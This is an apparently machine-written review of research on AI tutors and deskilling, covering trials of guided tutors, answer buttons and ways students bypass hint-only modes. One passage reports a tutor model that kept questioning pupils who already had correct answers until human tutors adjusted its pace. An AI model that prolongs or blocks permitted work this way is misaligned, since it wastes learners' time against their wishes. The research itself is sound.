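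Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that support which lightens the load for beginners, such as worked examples, may help learners less as they improve and even hold them back. Someone who already knows the method has to read through steps they could produce faster alone, and misses the practice of producing them. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* draws the same lesson for teachers from a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies and almost 6,000 learners. The blog adds that support may also affect motivation, since strong support may make a beginner feel competent but make an expert feel less in control.

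Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on computer tutors for mathematics, named this problem the *assistance dilemma* in 2007. Too much help from a tutor takes away the practice, but too little leaves the learner stuck. The best amount depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* quotes their view that no one will resolve the dilemma by deciding whether explanation or discovery is right in general. They presented it as an open research problem and gave no formula that a teacher could apply.

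### What calculators and satellite navigation did to skill

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's 2016 account of *cognitive offloading*, the use of outside aids to reduce mental effort. On this account, an aid improves performance on the task at hand, but people later remember less of the material they offloaded, or can do less with it unaided. They also decide when to use an aid based partly on mistaken beliefs about their own minds. For example, someone who underrates their memory may write down a great deal that they would have remembered anyway.

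According to research reviewed in *Designing Against Deskilling*, offloading can also free mental capacity for other work and improve memory for new material. Someone who has written down tomorrow's appointments, for example, can concentrate on what they are reading.

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported the most famous finding on this subject, that people remembered information less well when they expected to have access to it later. Other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of that work, including in a joint project that reran prominent social science experiments and published its results in 2018. Margondai and colleagues therefore mention the study as history, not as evidence. The failed replications remove the best-known reason to think that search engines weaken memory, but they don't refute Risko and Gilbert's broader account.

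The loss of skill that people feared from calculators mostly did not appear. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators got better at both calculation and problem solving. This is the strongest evidence against assuming that every new tool erodes skill. How reassuring it is depends partly on whether pupils had calculators during the tests, and Margondai and colleagues do not separate the results of tests with and without them.

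Dahmani and Bohbot found in 2020 that people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory of the kind that depends on the hippocampus, and that this memory declined more steeply over three years. The researchers didn't assign people to use navigation or a map, so some may have relied on navigation because they were already bad at finding their way. The steeper decline makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out a common cause such as driving less or ageing faster.

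A pupil with a calculator still has to see that a problem calls for 11 times 3, while a driver who follows spoken directions doesn't have to choose a turn or picture how the streets connect. That may explain why the findings differ, but two classroom meta-analyses and one observational study of drivers are too different to confirm it.

By this comparison a chatbot is closer to the navigation system, because it can read the question, choose the method and write out the result. Margondai and colleagues similarly argue that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can also do the composing. They call this a hypothesis with limited early support. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.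 That result can't show that technology protects people, since those with better cognition may find it easier to use, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on devices generally weakens the mind.

### Brain recordings and surveys of AI users

People who argue that AI is already weakening our thinking often cite studies like one from 2025, in which Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp sensors to record the brain's electrical activity in 54 people as they wrote essays. Some used a chatbot, some a search engine and some no tools. The more outside help people had, the weaker the connections recorded between brain regions. Chatbot users felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83 percent of them could not accurately quote from what they had just written.

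The recordings show people's brain activity during assisted work. Someone who writes only part of an essay would probably show less activity than someone who writes all of it, as would someone who hired a ghostwriter. Showing a loss of skill would require a fair test of unaided writing. People who can't quote an essay that a machine wrote may still be able to write one themselves.

The study's 54 participants were also split into three groups of only 18, so the 83 percent is 15 people. A 2026 comment by Kohrs and colleagues documents problems in the analysis and reporting. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most", which seems fair.

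Surveys reach far more people but can't separate causes from effects. Gerlich reported in 2025 that people who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially among the youngest. His statistical analysis linked the two through offloading, since heavy users offloaded more and people who offloaded more scored lower. Much the same pattern would appear whether AI weakened critical thinking or people who dislike hard thinking were quicker to hand it to a machine, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. The youngest participants also differ from the oldest in schooling and experience, not only in AI use.

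Lee and colleagues, also in 2025, asked 319 office and professional workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about the work. But the workers were judging their own thinking, and trusting a tool on a task it does well may be a sensible way to save effort. All three studies are weaker evidence about lost skill than the trials that randomly assigned people to practise with AI and then tested them without it.

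### A rule for sorting the steps

Together, the experiments suggest a way to divide the work between learners and AI. If learners will need to do a step alone later and can already do it with some effort, they should do it themselves. If they will need it later but can't do it yet, the AI should show them how, and they should then work through a new example without looking at the demonstration. If the step is not what they are there to learn, the AI can do it, as long as they can tell whether the result makes sense. Support that helps a beginner can hold back someone more skilled, so the teacher has to reassess this division every few weeks.

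Some parts of this rule have stronger support than others. Randomised experiments support having learners do the work of recalling and choosing a method themselves, and showing beginners a solution. Letting learners hand over everything else rests mainly on the calculator studies and on evidence that offloading can free mental capacity, so that part is the most likely to need changing.

A pupil learning to add fractions with different denominators might be given the problem (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. In the first lesson, the teacher would leave out the multiplication, because a beginner already has enough to hold in mind. The AI shows the whole addition, from the common denominator of 12 to the sum of 11/12. The pupil explains why the denominator had to be 12, then adds 1/3 and 2/5 without help. If the pupil can't do it, the AI shows another example. Leaving the pupil to struggle with a method they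 have never seen would be an undesirable difficulty.

Two weeks later the pupil can add fractions slowly, and the same demonstration would now take away the practice, so the pupil does every step of the full problem before the AI responds. A pupil who gets stuck can usefully ask for just enough help to carry on, such as "how do I find the bottom number?" According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, research on help-seeking distinguishes such requests from requests for the whole solution.

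The next term, in a chemistry lesson, the same pupil pours 2/3 of a litre and 1/4 of a litre into one flask and has to use 3/5 of the mixture. The arithmetic is the same, but the lesson is meant to teach chemistry.

| Step | First fractions lesson | Two weeks later | Chemistry lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to calculate, and in what order | Teacher chooses a single sum | Pupil | Pupil |
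| Estimate the answer | Pupil, with help | Pupil | Pupil |
| Find the common denominator, rewrite and add | AI shows it, pupil repeats it on a new sum | Pupil | AI or calculator |
| Multiply 11 by 3 and 12 by 5 | Not needed yet | Calculator, if the pupil knows the tables | AI or calculator |
| Reduce 33/60 to 11/20 | Not needed yet | Pupil | AI or calculator |
| Mark the work | AI | AI, once the pupil has given an answer | Pupil compares the result with the estimate |
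| Choose further problems | Teacher or AI | Teacher or AI, mixing several kinds | Not needed |

The pupil estimates in all three lessons, since an estimate is the cheapest protection against a wrong answer such as 5/4.

Teachers usually write practice problems, mark them and schedule the next session, so an AI can do these tasks without taking any practice away from the pupil. A chatbot could easily produce the mixed worksheets that the Florida classes used, and set more fractions problems a week or a month later.

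The pupil's sense of progress is a poor guide to when the steps need sorting again, as the confident rereaders showed. A better check is a few mixed problems, done without help about a week after the last practice. One might be 3/4 − 1/6 and the next 2/3 × 3/8. A pupil who gets 7/12 for the subtraction but starts the multiplication by looking for a common denominator has learned the procedure without learning when it is needed. That pupil needs more mixed problems and would gain little from another demonstration of how to add fractions.

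## Designing an AI tutor that teaches

A teacher can decide which steps pupils should do themselves, but a pupil working at home has only the software, so the software has to leave those steps to the pupil. Developers of guided tutors have to choose when help starts and stops, how much it reveals, what the tutor knows and which problem comes next. Researchers rarely test these choices separately. Most trials test a finished tutor, so a good result is stronger evidence for the combination of choices than for any one of them.

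### Asking for an attempt first

The guided tutor in Turkey began by asking what the student had done so far. Making an attempt helps students recall what they know and shows the tutor where they go wrong, which it can't see if they only paste in the question. For example, a student who answers 3/7 to 2/3 + 1/4 has clearly added the numerators together and the denominators together.

Some university teachers go further and have students try a hard problem before any teaching on it, an approach called *productive failure*. *DIY productive failure* reports that it improved performance in a large undergraduate biology course. The comparison group was a demanding one. Those students had *active learning*, in which short spells of teaching alternate with worksheets and questions to the whole class, and their instructors had refined it over several years. Both groups had human teachers, so the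 result supports having students attempt a problem before it is explained, but does not test a chatbot.

In the Berlin textbook experiment by Fischer and colleagues, students who had to read first gained less. That result and the research on worked examples for beginners are evidence against making learners wait.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation that shows the difficulty of tutoring a student who doesn't know how to start. The student, in a Python course, had to write code that checks whether a number is odd. When the tutor asked what the student had tried, the student replied, "I have literally no idea". The tutor suggested looking at the remainder after division. The student asked whether an "if" statement would help, then asked for the answer, and the tutor again asked what the student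 had tried. A worked example of a similar problem would probably have taught this student more than another request for an attempt.

Developers can also design the software so that students attempt a problem before getting help. On Eedi, a British mathematics platform, and Numi, a program that researchers built for a trial in Tennessee, the tutor steps in after a wrong answer. The tutor therefore doesn't need to ask for an attempt, although a student can still get help by typing any number.

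### Giving the smallest useful hint

A good hint helps learners take the next step themselves. A tutor might first ask a pupil stuck on 2/3 + 1/4 whether thirds and quarters are the same size. If that doesn't help, it could suggest finding a number that both 3 and 4 divide into, and say that the number is 12 only if the pupil is still stuck.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025), a study by Google and Eedi, compared tutoring by chat with prewritten hints among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, some received a written hint for that mistake and others entered a chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, which asked questions to try to lead pupils to their own mistake. A human tutor read every message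 LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on second try at the same question | Right on first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Chatting with a tutor helped pupils through the question in front of them much more than fixed text did, but most of that advantage had gone by the next topic, which they had to start alone. On that topic, LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may have been equally good. The trial had no group without help and did not compare small hints with large ones.

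Tutor CoPilot, a tool that suggests replies to human tutors during live sessions, gives more direct evidence on how much to reveal. Wang and colleagues tested it with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from historically under-served American communities. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a mathematics topic than pupils whose tutors did not. The gain was 9 points for pupils of the lower-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. According to *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, which probably explains the gain. The pupils never spoke to the AI, so they couldn't press it for answers.

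Hints also have drawbacks. Tutors in the British trial changed about one in nine of LearnLM's messages to adjust the pace, often because the pupil had lost patience with the questions. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to move on while the model kept asking them to explain it. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which withholding answers demotivated weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. In older tutoring programs, learners who kept requesting hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less, though they may have been weaker or less interested to begin with. A tutor could avoid both problems by showing the full solution after a few real attempts and then setting a new problem of the same kind.

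### Supplying checked solutions and common mistakes

Like the Turkish teachers, the British researchers gave their tutor, LearnLM, more than the question. They also gave it the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Tutors later reviewed the messages they had changed and found only five factual errors among the 3,617 messages LearnLM had drafted.

Checking the help a tutor gives may matter more than whether a person or an AI writes it. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a study by Pardos and Bhandari in which AI-written help produced learning gains comparable to those from help written by human tutors. However, the AI's help had serious quality problems, and a person had to approve each suggestion.

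None of these studies tested the same tutor with and without the teacher's material, so how much the material helps is unknown. It probably helped more in 2023, when GPT-4 got half of the Turkish practice problems wrong, than it does with current models. The AI tutors in *StudentBench* (2026) had only two general sets of instructions, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for tutoring. Students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, gained about as much from them as from human tutors. The researchers counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.25 SD, a generous margin because many effects in this field are smaller.

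A list of common mistakes may stay useful to an AI tutor longer than a list of answers, because even a model that solves every problem correctly lacks information about which method the class learned last week or which diagram half the class misread.

### Choosing the next problem

Chung and colleagues varied only the order of the practice problems in a five-month Python course for students from ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which held back answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

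The software described each student by three numbers: their starting level in a module, the highest level they could reach, and how fast they improved. Nobody can observe these numbers, so it kept many guesses at once. After each problem, an AI model estimated how many serious attempts the student had needed and how productively they had questioned the chatbot. The software then gave more weight to the guesses that best fitted those estimates. If a student solved a hard problem on the first serious attempt, for example, guesses that described a slow beginner lost weight. To choose each new problem, the software simulated many possible sequences, picked the one that led to the highest predicted skill, and set the first problem in it.

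On a written exam without devices, students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher than those with the fixed order (uncertainty range about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students, because the researchers excluded those who dropped out, were suspected of cheating or had a version of the programme that was not comparable. Dropout rates were similar in the two groups.

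Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for nearly the whole gain, so well-chosen problems seem to have helped mainly by keeping beginners working. Chung and colleagues caution that they did not randomly assign effort, so something else may explain both the effort and the scores. They also equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion is based on typical yearly gains in broad skills and is hard to apply to a first course in Python.

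Adapting the order of problems takes a lot of preparation. The Taipei course needed 40 problems for each of its ten modules, which teaching assistants checked, and a pilot the previous summer to calibrate the software. Teachers can also choose the problems themselves, as they did with Goblins, an AI tutor that 6,000 Arizona middle-school pupils could use in 2025–26. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who did less. But nobody assigned pupils to practise more, and keener pupils may have done better anyway.

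### Withdrawing help as skill grows

*Fading*, one response to the assistance dilemma, means withdrawing help step by step as a learner improves. On Monday, a tutor might show a pupil the whole solution to 2/3 + 1/4. On Wednesday, it could work through 1/2 + 2/5 but leave the last addition to the pupil, and on Friday it could give only the common denominator. The week after, it would give no help until the pupil had answered.

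There is little direct evidence that an AI tutor can do this well. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* summarises the closest experiment, in which Jordan and colleagues used a physics tutoring system called Rimac. For 37 high-school students, the system broke a step into smaller ones only if the student's earlier knowledge suggested a need. For another 35, it broke down every step. The two groups' learning gains did not differ significantly. With so few students, only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation would have counted as significant. The students also used the system for a single class period, too short for much fading to take place.

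An AI tutor also needs a record of what a learner can do before it can withdraw help sensibly. LearnLM had none, and one human tutor noticed that it greeted pupils as if they were new when they came back for a third session. The Taipei software kept such a record but used it to choose problems, not to reduce the chatbot's help. If a tutor withdraws help too soon, students may switch to a chatbot that still gives answers.

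### Finishing with unaided work

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a rule that made pupils show they could manage without help. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent one mathematics lesson on Numi, which offers videos, practice questions and worked solutions. The software randomly assigned whether each pupil also had an AI tutor, whether they had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, and which of two topics they practised.

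A week later everyone took a short test on both topics. The topic a pupil had not practised served as a check, because if the AI group had scored higher on both, it might just have had better pupils.

The three-in-a-row rule alone led pupils to answer 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, but it brought no clear gain on the test. Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and answered fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. Pupils with both the tutor and the rule scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first exercise's material than those with only the rule, but had no such lead on the topic they had not practised. The gain was only marginally significant, although it was about as large as the benefit of practising the topic at all. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* adds that the gain came mainly from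 the easiest questions, which were most like the practice.

Three correct answers in a row are weak proof of skill, since pupils can guess or repeat a method they saw a minute earlier. Requiring them also takes time from later topics. Mixed problems a week later would show the teacher which help pupils need again.

### Avoiding harm and beating good teaching

A tutor's good result means little unless you know what the other learners were doing. In Turkey, students with the guided tutor scored about 5 marks more than those with the unrestricted assistant. A seller could truthfully advertise that difference, but a school that replaced its textbook exercises with the tutor would gain nothing.

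In a trial at the Technical University of Munich that Contractor and Reyes summarise, 452 beginners had 90 minutes for a Java programming exercise. Some used a guided tutor called Iris, some used ordinary ChatGPT and some used no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but on a supervised test their gains were within 0.1 SD of the no-AI group's. ChatGPT caused no measurable harm that Iris could have prevented, and students learned no more with Iris than from the exercise alone. After exclusions, the researchers analysed only 275 of the students.

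The best-known evidence that an AI tutor can do better than good teaching comes from a Harvard study, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025), of 194 students in an introductory physics course. In one week, half the students attended an active-learning class while the other half covered the same topic at home with an AI tutor. The next week, they swapped and studied a new topic. The tutor's instructions included step-by-step solutions, which it revealed one step at a time.

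The median score on a short test was 2.75 points before the lessons. Afterwards it was 3.5 for students who had been in class and 4.5 for those who had used the tutor, so the gain with the tutor was more than twice as large. The typical student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class.

Students took the test straight after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later. The trial covered only two lessons at one highly selective university. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the "at-home" sessions took place at fixed times under supervision over Zoom, and few students work like that on their own. Kestin told KQED that when he tried the tutor on homework, it looked helpful for basic problems but not for advanced ones.

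Another large gain came from Nigeria, where De Simone and colleagues gave secondary-school students extra English lessons after school for six weeks. Students used Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores rose by 0.23 SD compared with students outside the programme, and by 0.31 SD on a wider test that also covered AI and digital skills. The comparison students had no extra lessons, so six weeks of extra English with a teacher and a good workbook, without Copilot, might have produced some or all of the gain.

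| Trial | What the comparison group had | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, guided tutor | The same practice with books and notes | No gain on the exam |
| Munich, guided tutor | The same exercise without AI | −0.07 SD |
| Tennessee, Numi with the three-in-a-row rule | The same software and rule without AI | About 3 points on practised material |
| Britain, supervised LearnLM | A human tutor | 5.5 points on the next topic, possibly chance |
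| Harvard, physics tutor | An active-learning class | More than double the gain |
| United States, Tutor CoPilot | Human tutors without the tool | 4 points more likely to master a topic |
| Nigeria, Copilot with teachers | No extra lessons | +0.23 SD in English |
| Taipei, adaptive order | The same AI tutor with a fixed order | +0.15 SD |

Several trials suggest that a well-designed AI tutor can avoid harming learning. Only the Harvard trial compared a tutor that students used alone with good classroom teaching, so the claim that a tutor teaches more than a good class rests mostly on that trial's two physics lessons.

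### A course tutor that few students used

The University of Maryland planned to offer a study assistant to all 40,000 of its students and, according to Barshay, its provost asked for a trial first. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report on the trial in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. It involved 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly assigned them within each group. Half the instructors added the assistant to their course websites, and the others taught without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used materials the instructor selected.

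Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (P < 0.10). Recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions, quizzes and assignments, fell by 0.90 SD in sections of the same course. Students whose parents had not been to university lost more than twice as much as the others. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 73.8 percent of requests, for practice or test preparation in 11.3 percent, and for feedback on their own work in only 0.7 percent.

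These requests suggest that students used the assistant as a source of answers, but the more basic problem was that few students used it at all. The full paper, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), reports that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those used it only once. The assistant had a tutor mode that led students towards an answer, but its default mode answered directly, and only two instructors had it set to tutor mode at the end of the term. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about guided tutoring.

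Low use also makes the size of the loss hard to believe. If the assistant had harmed only the 15 percent of students who opened it, their grades would need to have fallen by about 1.9 SD (0.29 ÷ 0.15) to lower the average by 0.29 SD. A fall that large would take an average student to about the bottom 3 percent of the class. Bartanen concludes that the harm, if it is real, must have come some other way. For example, announcing an official assistant might have encouraged students to use other chatbots more freely. Chance differences between the two sets of instructors could also explain part of the gap, since an instructor who marks strictly or sets few online quizzes lowers the figures for a whole class.

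A final grade also measures different things than a closed-book test. Suppose a course gives 50 percent of the grade for exams, 30 percent for homework and 20 percent for online participation. A student with 80 in exams, 90 in homework and 100 in participation gets an 87. If participation drops to 60, the grade falls to 79, although the student knows as much as before. If a chatbot does the homework, the grade can rise without any added learning. Some instructors also *curve* grades, adjusting each class to a similar average, which would hide an improvement by the whole class. The Maryland grades may reflect lost learning, lost participation or both.

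Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, avoided most of these problems. They counted only uncurved marks from supervised exams in which students could not use AI. Their trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The instructors designed their own AI tools, including tutors that asked questions, exam practice and role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get their tool immediately or a term later. They compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes, so differences in how strictly instructors marked could not distort the result.

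Exam scores rose by 0.26 SD in a comparison of class averages (range 0.02 to 0.51) and by 0.32 SD in a comparison of individual students. Attendance and other measures of engagement did not change. The result is encouraging, but the analysis of learning included only 44 of the trial's 67 class-terms. The researchers dropped ten because students could have used AI in the exams, a sensible rule but one they had not planned in advance. They also dropped two classes that had barely used their AI tools, one because the instructor had not had time to make the answers accurate enough. Analyses that included those two classes gave similar results.

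The trial was too small to show which of the instructors' designs worked. Students in the comparison classes could presumably also use ordinary chatbots for their coursework, as most students now can, so part of the gain may have come from drawing students away from chatbots that give answers. A class in which nobody used AI might have done just as well.

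## Getting learners to do the work when answers are available

A guided tutor can withhold a solution only while the student keeps using the tutor. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a lecturer who built one for a course of about fifteen second-year university students. It was excellent for students who wanted to understand the material, but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted chatbot was "two browser tabs away".

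### Why learners hand over the work

Homework usually earns marks for right answers, whoever produced them. A student with problems due at midnight can copy the answers and get the marks, and the harm to their learning only appears at the exam. For the Chinese pupils, the full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*.

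*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a junior researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger reward later. AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed, but removes the learning that comes from doing the work. If resisting a quick reward takes effort, the temptation to use AI can leave researchers worse off even if they never use it. AI can also increase the skill people acquire in the model, so it shows how a shortcut could do harm, but not that it usually does.

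A clear explanation can also make learners think they understand more than they do. Someone reading that 2/3 + 1/4 becomes 8/12 + 3/12 may find every step obvious and still be unable to find the common denominator alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a 2005 study by Koriat and Bjork in which learners overestimated how well they would do on a test without the support they had while studying. The Turkish pupils who thought they had learned as much as their classmates probably made the same mistake.

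Telling learners what AI does to their skill is not enough, because some already know and hand over the work anyway.

### A chess trial with an answer button

Stefanos Poulidis worked with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who had run the Turkish trial, on a 12-week training course for chess players. In *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, a summary of their paper, the university teacher Glessmer (2026) reports that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year. They could earn bonuses of up to $150.

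The players practised on an app against a chess engine set to their level. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted every player to positions with an especially good move, without saying what it was. After the player moved, it confirmed the choice or showed and explained the move they had missed. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

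Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30 percent, while those without it improved by 64 percent. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again some weeks later. Players with the button pressed it about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They also played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said the button made training less rewarding.

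Pressing the button seems to have done the most harm in positions that were hard but within the player's ability, and little in very easy or very hard ones. The players chose when to press it, so this finding is less certain than the gap between the groups. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less, but stronger players lost as much as weaker ones.

The players knew that the button was hurting their learning. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on", according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. When the players with the button were asked what they would choose for future training, 40 percent picked no tips at all, the most popular answer. Fudenberg and Levine's model would predict this, since someone who finds a shortcut hard to resist may prefer not to have it.

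The trial that Poulidis describes as a comparison between system-timed and learner-timed help also varied the kind of help. The system's alerts only pointed to a position, while the learners' button gave the answer. The trial is therefore good evidence against adding an answer button, but much weaker evidence that software times hints better than learners do. It also had no randomly assigned group that trained without AI. Both groups improved more than club members who did not take part, but those members may have been less keen.

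Learners seem to ask for AI feedback at the wrong times. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied the records of 52,000 people on an online chess platform. The players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after a success than after a failure, although feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse.

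### Getting round the hints

Educational software has long withheld answers, and pupils have long found ways to get them anyway. Some click through the hints until they reach the answer, which researchers call *gaming the system*. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) reports that earlier studies repeatedly linked this behavior to poorer learning, soon afterwards and in the longer term. Baker and colleagues have suggested that these pupils may be managing their work carefully, but to finish it rather than learn from it.

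ChatGPT now has Study Mode, Gemini has Guided Learning and Claude has Learning Mode, all of which respond to students with guiding questions. These modes are optional, so students can avoid them by using the ordinary chatbot.

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 students in a programming course an AI assistant that would not write code unless they pressed a "See Solution" button. Half the students pressed it on at least one of three problems, and 14 percent pressed it on all three. Students who pressed it every time averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never did. Pressing the button may not have caused that gap, since weaker students had more reason to press it.

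The students gave several reasons for pressing the button, including time pressure, poor self-control and curiosity. The lecturers had told them they were welcome to use it. Some students may also have pressed it because the solution feature could see the problem they were working on, while the restricted assistant could not.

Giving the restricted assistant more information did not make it more popular in a later trial by some of the same researchers. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 132 programming students to one of four assistants, none of which would write a full solution. Two replied only with questions and two gave short explanations. In each pair, only one assistant could see the problem and the student's code.

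Students rated the assistant that asked questions and could see their work as the least helpful for finishing the tasks, at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others. One called it "super rigid". Of the students assigned to it, 23 percent admitted using another chatbot, compared with 9 to 15 percent in the other groups, a difference that could be chance. The true share who used another chatbot may be higher, because the researchers excluded students who never used their assigned assistant. They found no significant difference between the groups in how well students could explain one of the bugs afterwards.

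Hints can be especially discouraging for weaker students. In *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave 157 Korean pupils aged 13 and 14 an assistant that helped them write English step by step. They closely read 15 pupils' chats. The five strongest pupils expressed confusion or annoyance about 4 times per session, compared with about 12 times for the middle group and 11 for the weakest. Weaker pupils often answered hint after hint with "I don't know", and most of their complaints came late in the session, when time was running out.

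Two to three weeks later the pupils wrote an essay on the same topic without help. The strongest group correctly reused 66 percent of the sentences they had built with the assistant, and the weakest group 14 percent. The researchers had sorted the pupils into groups by their marks on that same essay, so pupils who remembered few sentences were likely to end up in the weakest group. This makes the gap poor evidence that hints fail weaker pupils. The study also had no control group, so it is better evidence that hints annoyed weaker pupils than that hints taught them less than answers would have.

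### Showing learners how they use AI

An alternative is to leave the answers available and try to change how often people ask for them. In the main experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without help. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise without AI, with an AI assistant alone, or with the assistant plus one or both of two additions. The assistant gave guidance at first but supplied the full answer on request.

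One addition was a short message after each problem, written by an AI model. It described how the participant had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. The other was a reward of points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had used no AI or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

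| Group | Practice problems with a full-answer request | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and messages | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, messages and reward | 10% | 64% |

The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right (odds ratio 1.51). An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so 1 means no difference.

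These figures make the benefit look larger than the raw scores do. The two groups with messages got about 66 percent of the test questions right, compared with 60 percent for the two AI groups without messages, an odds ratio of about 1.3. The published ratio is higher because it estimates the change for a given person, and such estimates are further from 1 than a comparison of averages when people differ widely in ability. The uncertainty ranges are 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and 0.98 to 2.33 for test answers. Both results were significant on the planned tests, which looked for an effect in only one direction, but would have narrowly missed significance on the more common two-sided test.

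The people who got messages did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the messages may have prevented a loss but did not add to what ordinary practice teaches. There may have been little loss to prevent, since the group with only the assistant scored 3 points below the no-AI group, a gap that could easily be chance. Fewer than 40 percent of the assistant-only group ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61 percent of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment mainly asked for answers. Every participant also saw the correct solution after each problem, so even those who copied had something to study.

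About 38 percent of people who got the messages asked for an answer at least once, almost the same share as in the group with only the assistant. But after asking for one answer, people asked again on the next problem 56 percent of the time with messages, compared with 70 percent without. The messages did not make people better at predicting their own scores, so they may have worked more as reminders than as corrections to a false sense of learning.

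The reward did not significantly change test scores or requests for full answers. It did make people use the assistant less (odds ratio 0.39 for asking for any help). They also seemed to ask for guidance less often, even though asking for it lost them no points. That drop could be chance.

*HelpCoach* (2026) tested software that guides learners in asking an AI for help with a problem. Its users' retention scores rose by 1.9 on average, compared with 0.3 for users of an ordinary chatbot. Because the comparison group also had AI, the result does not show that HelpCoach is better than practising alone.

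### Charging for help

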